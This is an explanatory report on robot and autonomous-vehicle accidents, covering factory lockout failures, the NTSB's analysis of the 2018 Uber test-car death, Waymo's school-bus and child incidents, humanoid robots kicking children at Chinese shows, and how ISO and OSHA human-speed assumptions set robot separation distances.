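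The opposing view is that production often leaves workers little choice. Helander and Karwan spent time at a factory where robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets. The operators had to clean the welding tip about 30 times a day, close to the arm. The workplace had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedure, and the line painted on the floor to mark the robot's reach had faded. A two-minute lockout for each cleaning would have added an hour a day. A rule like that is hard to keep, particularly where managers bought the robot to speed up production.

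Lee, Shin and Lim similarly attribute entry to dangerous places, which they class as unsafe behaviour, to heavy workloads, haste, badly ordered work and tight delivery deadlines. They examined three companies' risk assessments and found that none had considered these pressures. Their explanation is a plausible interpretation of accident records, but they did not compare workers under more and less pressure.

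How researchers classify accidents affects which view the statistics seem to support. In the Korean study, almost two thirds of accidents were classed as unsafe behaviour. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites Japanese investigations that blamed faults in the control system's electronics for more than half of robot accidents and human error for less than 20%. The robots, period and definitions all differ. Guo and colleagues counted a missing protective stop as a robot error because international standards require one. An accident in which a worker enters without lockout and the robot cannot detect people therefore counts as both a human and a robot error in their data, whereas researchers who allow only one direct cause have to choose between the two.

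Elsea's death is difficult to explain as one worker's disobedience. Manufacturing Dive, citing the Justice Department's statement, reports that four people went in together and nobody followed the lockout procedure, with supervisors present. The company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating a federal safety standard and, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020), agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. It contested OSHA's separate citations, and in a March 2023 *Briefing Notice* the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission asked both sides to argue whether a judge had correctly classed several of the violations as wilful.

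Rule-breaking is a better explanation in the Michigan case, because the operator could have put the robot on hold, though a gap wide enough to walk through made the rule easy to break. Discipline would have achieved little at the welding factory, where workers had to go to the arm 30 times a day to do their job. Automatic welding-tip cleaners, now common in robot welding cells, remove most of those visits.

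## The Uber test car that did not expect a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 metres away, but the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

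The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore unusually precise about the assumptions built into the software.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was dark, but street lamps lit the road. Herzberg crossed from the left at a point with no pedestrian crossing, while the car approached in the right-hand lane at about the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

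### The last six seconds

In this timeline, taken from the NTSB's account of the logs, the "next lane" is the one to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
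| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
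| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The car lost some speed before the alarm, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### How each new label erased her movement

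The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its track history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). It assigned each label a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

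Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the track history. It treated Herzberg as a new object with a single known position, which gave no speed or direction, so at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact it went back to predicting that she would stay still.

When a label lasted a little longer, the prediction was still wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of her past positions to use. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 42 cm and 14 cm in those times, which was probably too little sideways movement to outweigh the typical goal of a car or cyclist. The full 5.6 seconds of positions would have made it obvious that she was walking towards the car's lane.

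When an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. This can make sense, because a new label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. But the software also made each new prediction without accounting for errors in the last one, whereas some later prediction models track how reliable their predictions are. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

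### A rule about where people cross

The software also assigned the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Even with this rule, the software might have predicted from Herzberg's speed alone that she would cross, if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label. It never did label her a pedestrian, so the two weaknesses made each other worse. The NTSB is unclear about why the label was wrong, attributing it in one passage to the lack of a crosswalk and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

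Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its training course for safety drivers used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. At the crash site, a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. There were signs against crossing there, and the nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

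Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to the car. The NTSB also found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood and thought it might have impaired her judgement. Neither fact makes the software's rule a better prediction of where people actually walk, which engineers need to know as well as who has priority.

### The one-second delay before braking

Strictly speaking, the crosswalk rule is an assumption about place. The design also contained a timing assumption, about the safety driver.

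The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to slow at more than 7 m/s², or required braking to build up faster than a set limit. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the driver was supposed to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

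No alarm sounded when the delay began, so the design relied on the driver to notice the danger and react within a second. If the danger remained after that, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The safety driver looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so her reaction took roughly as long as the delay. A driver who first noticed Herzberg when the delay began, and reacted as quickly, would have begun to steer about 0.2 seconds before impact.

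The delay probably made less difference than it seems to. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that without it, but with Uber's braking limits unchanged, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The main obstacle was the limit on how quickly braking could build up, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. Most of the useful time had passed before the delay began, during the four seconds when the software was predicting that she would stay out of the way.

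### The driver, the factory brakes and the company

Nothing compensated for the software's mistake because of three other failures. First, the driver was inattentive. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

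Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In some versions, slowing down was enough to give her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

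Uber's safety management was also poor. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

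The NTSB listed the prediction errors in its findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed, but left them out of its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system is bound to make mistakes, so safety depends on the other layers of protection around it. This reasoning is sensible for a test car, but it is in tension with the NTSB's own conclusion that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and it offers little reassurance about a car with no driver.

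It is unclear whether the accident would have happened if Herzberg had used a crosswalk, as the designers assumed pedestrians would. The software would have predicted that a pedestrian there would cross, but it might still have labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed its software to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's automatic braking on and put two people in each car. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers knew which accident the software had to avoid, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

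### The child in Santa Monica, January 2026

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a safety driver. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of traffic and hurried into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The robotaxi, travelling the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with the right side of its front end. She had minor injuries.

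In Tempe, the sensors had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds. In Santa Monica, the queue probably hid the child until she stepped out, so the robotaxi's speed before she appeared mattered more than any prediction about her in particular. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation by the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examines whether the car was cautious enough for a place with young children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at drop-off time.

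The robotaxi was travelling well below the 25 mph limit, although a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres before the point of impact. Carscoops, a car news site, reports that it hit the girl at 6 mph, and that Waymo said its system had reacted faster than a human would have. If it braked steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it from 15 mph, while from 25 mph it would have hit her at about 19 mph. Its low speed therefore probably spared her a worse injury, and a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Neither agency had published a finding on the cause by early September.

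### Robotaxis that moved off too soon at school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off and wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car passed near children who were getting off.

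This was a premature action, a robot movement that begins before people have finished the step or given the signal it depends on. Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem before August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, even though the bus was displaying a signal to wait.

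Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault, but the incidents continued. The Austin school district in Texas recorded 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem.

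At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus. The robotaxi had waited as it should, but the end of its wait depended on an answer from a person in Michigan rather than on the bus's signal. The failure resembles that of a factory robot restarted by a colleague who hasn't checked the cell.

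In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore did not end the problem, but the cars may have passed buses less often afterwards, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete and the period after it was much longer. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

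### How the injury rates compare

A single accident doesn't show how often robotaxis hurt people. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and by October they were driving about two million a week. The company said in December 2025 that it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

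If that figure is roughly right, Waymo cars are much safer for pedestrians per mile than human drivers are. But the figure is the company's own, and a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar streets, because a mile in a city centre involves far more pedestrians than a mile on a motorway. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs to NHTSA. Injury crashes with pedestrians are rare enough that a few more or fewer can change the ratio considerably. Fatal crashes are rarer still, so 100 million miles is too few to compare deaths reliably.

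Counting reports without reading them can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. In a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, a human-driven car struck a cyclist, and the falling bicycle hit a stopped Waymo car. Waymo still had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

A low injury rate can hide a fault that appears in only one situation. The 12 school-bus citations came from about seven weeks of driving, a rate of roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus, so illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus would be a more useful measure. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by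 US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, since five of the six cars that passed the Austin bus in January were not Waymo's. But the August software release put the same fault into the whole driverless fleet, many more cars than one human driver's bad habit would affect.

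## Performing humanoids that struck children in 2026

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performing a martial-arts routine kicked a young boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The robot was probably a G1, a model about 1.3 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. Over the previous seven months, humanoids at other Chinese venues had reportedly struck three other children and knocked over an elderly spectator.

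Robot shows have multiplied quickly. *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (Hu, 2026), a report on who is liable when such shows injure people, cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to 10 billion in 2026. Operators need no licence, and a former rental worker told Hu that a quick learner can operate a typical robot after an hour or two.

### The kick in Urumqi

The video shows a robot in a blue clown wig spinning and kicking the boy, who doubles over, and then backing away (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). The organisers said the boy had no serious injury and did not need hospital treatment (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*). TVB News reports that his parents went to the police (2026, *China robot attack on a boy mid-show*).

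Accounts differ on whether the boy moved towards the robot. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that he leaned in close. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children and kicking one who did not expect it. If the second account is right, the robot came to the boy, and he would have had to back away to be safe.

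Much else is unverified. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as "likely" a G1 and the cause of the kick as not established. The parents said that staff were controlling the robot and did not help afterwards, but the source is *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) relays a milder complaint from the Shanghai Daily, in which the mother called the staff "slow to react". The subheading of Prada's article attributes to engineers the claim that the robot worked "as intended", but the article names no engineer.

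The quoted force of the kick is also doubtful. Lim gives no source for the figure of about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The number may come from a motor rating, since Futurism reports that the G1's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque, a measure of turning force.

The force of a kick depends on the moving mass, its speed and how quickly the body stops it. If 3 kg of leg hits at 4 metres per second, the average force is 600 newtons when the leg stops in 20 ms, but 100 newtons when it takes 120 ms. The mass, speed and stopping times here are illustrative, and none of the reports cites a measurement.

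### The dance in March

The evidence for the March incident is weaker. In a video first shared on 21 March, a dancing robot veers towards spectators with its arms extended. Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* reports that the robot allegedly hit a boy in the face. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) places the incident in a shopping mall and says the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. That summary is AI-generated and does not name the robot's model.

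Lim identifies the robot as a G1 but places the accident at a festival in Shanxi, not Shaanxi. The two provinces' names are easy to confuse in English, so this is probably the same event. Kowal reports that nobody was seriously hurt.

### How a stored routine works

A robot's kick or dance often begins as a recording of a human performer. Engineers convert the performer's movements into ones that the robot's joints can make. The result is a stored motion, a timed list of target poses.

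The robot cannot simply replay the stored motion, because a small error in how one foot pushes off could tip it over. Engineers therefore commonly train a controller by trial and error in simulation, where the robot earns points for matching the motion and loses them for falling. The simulation also applies random pushes and varies the floor friction so that the controller learns to recover its balance.

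During the show, the controller typically updates its commands dozens of times a second. It receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt and rotation of the body, and the current position in the stored motion. It then gives each joint a target angle, and the motor applies a torque that depends on how far the joint is from the target:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

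This basic loop does not represent the audience. If a child's body blocks the leg, the gap between the target and actual angles widens, so the motor pushes harder, up to its limit. Meanwhile, the stored motion usually keeps advancing. The loop relies on everyone staying out of the robot's reach from the first pose to the last.

A robot with cameras can still work this way if its controller doesn't use them. Small slips of the feet may also gradually carry the robot off its planned path, because some controllers reproduce the body's pose without measuring where the robot is on the floor.

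### Did these robots work this way?

The best evidence comes from an accident in March 2026 at a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province, where four humanoids were performing on a stage. Hu reports that staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot's leg hit a boy during a continuous martial-arts sequence. A representative of the rental company said that once a robot had received its command, it could not stop the performance in time. This is consistent with the robot following a stored routine, although the company had an interest in presenting the accident as unavoidable.

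In the Urumqi case, Kowal's description of a pre-programmed routine and the parents' claim about staff control could both be right. TechRadar explains that such robots usually combine remote control with "canned action", so an operator may have walked the robot past the children and then triggered a stored kick. TechRadar also writes that these robots can avoid objects, but without the robot's logs or software settings, it is impossible to tell whether any obstacle detection was active during the kick. The March robot's path is consistent with drift, but a steering mistake would look much the same.

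A clearer case of operator error happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, in November 2025. Ziniu News' *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives the mother's account of the surveillance video. An operator moved the robot towards a group of kindergarten children, and it took two steps, turned and kicked a five-year-old girl who was standing still. She eventually lost four baby teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal.

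In the fifth accident, in Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and knocked over an elderly spectator, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

| Place and date | Who closed the distance | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | The robot, under an operator's control | None, according to the family |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | The robot, after leaving its path | No physical barrier |
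| Linyi, March 2026 | The boy, by crossing the cordon | Cordon and spoken warnings |
| Shaanxi or Shanxi, March 2026 | Apparently the robot | Not reported |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Disputed | No hard barrier |

Linyi is the only case where a child clearly did something the organisers had assumed would not happen. In Xiangyang and Chengdu, the people hit were where spectators would normally be, so their timing does not explain the accidents.

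Better evidence may never become public. A lawyer told Hu that police assign responsibility after a road crash, but that robot accidents often have no trusted third party to do so. Ziniu News reports that the Xiangyang family repeatedly asked for the robot's operating logs and the operator's training records, but had received neither by late August. They later reached a settlement.

### Why a balancing robot is hard to stop

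When a factory arm makes a protective stop, brakes can hold its joints while the motors lose power. A humanoid in the middle of a kick is standing on one foot and needs its motors to constantly correct its balance. If a protective stop cuts the power, the robot's legs fold and it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Locking the joints can also make it topple.

There is little time to correct a fall. If a rigid body starts to tip from rest with its centre of mass at height h, a small lean grows approximately as

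lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, a plausible height for a G1, the lean doubles in about 0.35 seconds. Futurism gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds, or 32 kg. Falling to the ground would release about 200 joules, as much as a 10 kg bag dropped from two metres.

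To stop more safely, a humanoid has to put its raised foot down, take a step if necessary and crouch. This requires time, floor space and working motors, and the foot may have to land where a child is standing.

Once the robot is on the ground, cutting the power is usually the better choice. Futurism describes another G1 that fell at a show earlier in 2026, then thrashed its limbs and made a man's nose bleed. Unitree's newer H2-X also fell at an event in Hangzhou in October, losing part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

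ISO has been developing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need continuous control to stay upright. The standard was still an early draft in 2025, after Unitree had begun selling the G1. Because it covers industrial robots, even a finished edition would not be written for shows in shopping malls.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were not keeping up with the technology. An amusement park manager told China Newsweek that operators do not know how to comply because the industry has no common standard.

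### What 126 events can and cannot show

The most detailed classification of humanoid accidents comes from Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, who sorted 126 events into twelve modes.

| Accident mode | Events | Accident mode | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall onto a person | 18 | Conflict while moving around | 9 |
| Arm or torso strike | 15 | Harm from a tool | 9 |
| Movement after a perception error | 13 | Startled person | 8 |
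| Crush or pinch at handover | 12 | Instability while carrying together | 8 |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | Control or power fault | 7 |
| Contact with a swinging leg | 10 | Stop or restart mishap | 6 |

These figures are not accident rates, because Wen did not measure how long the robots had been operating. Wen drew the events from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Wen excluded staged and promotional videos, but people still choose what to post, and a fall is more likely to attract viewers than a robot that stops slightly late. Even in a random sample, 18 events out of 126 would be consistent with a true share of 9% to 21%, so the order of the most common modes could easily be due to chance.

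Wen and a hired contractor labelled the events independently and agreed closely on the warning signs, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that the labelling was consistent, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. The events also come from industrial tasks such as assembly and carrying, and none of the named robots was made by Unitree. The 8% share for leg contact therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk at a martial-arts show.

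The timing results are more useful, though they come from the same sample. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs, such as a foot slip and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Wen proposes estimating the probability of an accident from these signs:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different kinds of warning sign, q is how often they have occurred within a time window, and a, b and c are constants that Wen set. In a simulated fall, the estimate rose from 0.12 after one sign to 0.46 after two and 0.81 after three. The robot takes protective action when the estimate exceeds 0.7, which happened after 1.12 seconds, when its centre of mass had already passed the stability margin. The simulated robot recovered, but Wen did not test the method on a real one.

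### Barriers, operators and onboard detection

A solid barrier protects people without having to detect them or react in time. It fails if children can climb over it, as they did with the Linyi cordon, or if it is too close to the robot. The gap between them has to allow for the robot's kick, any steps or drift, and its length if it falls. The separation distances engineers calculate for robot arms do not normally include a fall. Barriers also rule out shows in which children dance with the robot or touch it.

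An operator should check that the area is clear before triggering a kick, because there may be too little time to stop it afterwards. In the Japanese experiment described earlier, people took 0.53 seconds on average to release a button they were already holding. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 74 cm in that time, and much of the kick may already be over. Checking beforehand fails when the operator misjudges the distance, as in Xiangyang, or when a child runs in after the kick has started. The park manager interviewed by China Newsweek requires a separate safety officer at every show and clears the crowd before large movements, but said that such precautions depend on each venue's self-discipline.

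A robot's sensors could do the same check automatically, but Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by Hu, warned that crowds easily block them and that obstacle avoidance is not always reliable when a robot moves fast. The G1's camera and lidar are in its head, which turns with the body during a spin. A costume can also cover them, though there is no evidence that the wig did so in Urumqi.

The robot would also need a large clear area around it before starting a kick it cannot safely interrupt. If detection takes 0.3 seconds and the kick 0.8 seconds, a child running at 2.5 metres per second covers 2.75 metres in that time. With another metre for the robot's leg and step, the area would have to extend almost four metres in every direction, so a robot that applied this rule would rarely kick in a crowded mall.

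Zhou recommends solid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, and compulsory limits on torque and range of movement. Many shows do not reduce either, because they want a more impressive performance. Weaker movements would make a blow less harmful if the other protections failed, but a falling robot would be just as heavy. A pilot scheme in Beijing requires a safety officer at commercial robot shows and, at fixed venues, an electronic fence to keep the robot inside its performance area. Such a fence might have helped in Chengdu, but it would not have kept the boy in Linyi off the stage.

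## The human speed written into robot safety standards

Humanoid shows have no common safety standard, but engineers who install robots in factories can calculate how far people need to be from a moving arm. They usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second (m/s), a brisk pace of almost 6 km/h, and reach at 2.0 m/s.

### Which standards apply

Both figures come from ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards such as light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats. ISO published the third edition in November 2024. Engineers multiply the human speed by the time the machine takes to stop, then add allowances.

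*Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains how to choose between the two speeds. If the reaching speed gives a distance of more than 0.5 metres, engineers may use the walking speed instead, but the distance must still be at least 0.5 metres. This makes sense because a hand can move faster than a walking person only until the arm is fully stretched, and after that the rest of the body has to follow.

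For example, ignoring the allowances, a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds needs 0.40 metres at the reaching speed. One that takes 0.4 seconds would need 0.80 metres, so the engineer may use the walking speed instead and get 0.64 metres. If the machine takes 0.28 seconds, the walking speed gives only 0.45 metres, which the engineer has to increase to 0.50.

In 2016, ISO applied the same approach to collaborative robots in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to EU-OSHA, ISO added the specification's requirements to its main robot standard, ISO 10218, when it revised that standard in 2025. The second part of ISO 10218, on complete robot installations, now covers speed and separation monitoring as well as the force limits for contact. Much of the research still cites the 2016 specification.

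### Calculating the distance

*A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) sets out the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for the protective separation distance, Sp:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table applies it to an arm moving at 1 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a stop over 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
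| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor registers it | 0.12 m |
| Zd + Zr | Possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.11 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the required distance, so the result depends heavily on the walking speed the engineer assumes. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.20 metres in 0.4 seconds, which raises the required distance to 1.67 metres. A robot set to stop at 1.11 metres therefore leaves 0.56 metres too little.

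The runner would hit the arm 0.23 to 0.29 seconds after crossing the limit, depending on how much of the allowances for intrusion and measurement error had been used up. The arm would still be moving at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. Most of the impact speed would come from the runner, but a moving arm can also push someone against a table or wall.

When a robot stops faster, both it and the person cover less distance before it stops. If the robot in the example reacted and braked in half the time, it would need 0.67 metres for someone walking and 0.95 metres for someone running. It could then protect a runner with less space than the slower robot needs for a walker. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* therefore calls on robot manufacturers to improve stopping performance and publish better data on it.

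Slow sensing has the opposite effect. The computers in the test home described earlier took about 0.2 seconds to determine that an arm should retreat. With that reaction time, the robot in the example would need 1.37 metres. The relevant reaction time is the safety system's. In a factory, that system usually runs separately from any learned policy and can override it.

The intrusion allowance, C, also varies widely. An allowance of 0.12 metres suits a sensor that can detect a hand. A scanner at ankle height detects only legs, so the engineer has to assume that the person may be reaching forward. Allowing 0.85 metres for a long arm would raise the total in the example to 1.84 metres.

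The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a calculation for hazards that move. As Pilz describes it, a single term covers the machine's movement when the person could approach from any direction:

SM = v₀T − (d/2)tₘ² + (a/2)t꜀²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, T is the total time to stop, d is the deceleration, tₘ is the braking time, a is the possible acceleration and t꜀ is the control system's response time. For a robot moving at a steady speed before it brakes, as in the example, SM is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 metres, the same as Sr and Ss combined. The formula's last term allows for a machine that is speeding up when someone appears, but there is no similar term for a person who speeds up.

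### Where 1.6 metres per second came from

The 1.6 m/s in American safety rules was originally a hand speed. In 1935, Löbl published a study, in Berlin, of metal presses that workers started by pushing two levers, one with each hand. He wanted to know how far the levers had to be from the press so that a worker could not let go and reach in before it closed.

Garnett, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, describe how Löbl timed five men over 79 trials. The fastest hand reached 1.58 m/s, later rounded to 1.6, and Löbl apparently believed that no human hand could move faster. OSHA added the figure to its press rules in 1974 and still uses it, as 63 inches per second, in its online guide, the *Machine Guarding eTool*. Garnett reports in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* that American standards bodies later adopted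 it for robots as well.

ISO's figure is the same, but it describes walking speed, and the match may be a coincidence. ISO based the first edition of ISO 13855, published in 2002, on a 1998 European standard. The introduction says that the distances come from data on population groups likely to be found in European countries, and warns designers of non-industrial equipment that the data are from industrial experience.

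### How fast people reach

Later experiments found that many people's hands moved faster than Löbl's figure. In 1987, the NIOSH researchers Pizatella and Moll tested 60 machine operators on a simulated press. The operators' fastest reaches averaged 1.34 m/s, but younger workers could exceed 2.0 m/s. Pizatella and Moll concluded that protecting every operator would require assuming a hand speed of 3.0 m/s.

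The original analysis had used only each operator's fastest reach from each starting position. Jensen (2017), in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, reanalysed the data using all 240 reaches from each position. Garnett and colleagues ran a new experiment with 60 students aged 19 to 30, using motion-capture cameras to track each student's fingertip from the start button to the target.

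| Group and starting height | Faster than 1.6 m/s | Faster than 2.0 m/s | Speed that covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators, waist | 5–10% | 2–5% | 1.88 m/s |
| Machine operators, shoulder | 10–25% | 5–10% | 2.14 m/s |
| Students, waist | Under 5% | Almost none | 1.51 m/s |
| Students, shoulder | Over 90% | 60–70% | 2.83 m/s |

The percentages for operators refer to individual reaches, while those for students refer to people, because Garnett and colleagues averaged each student's three attempts.

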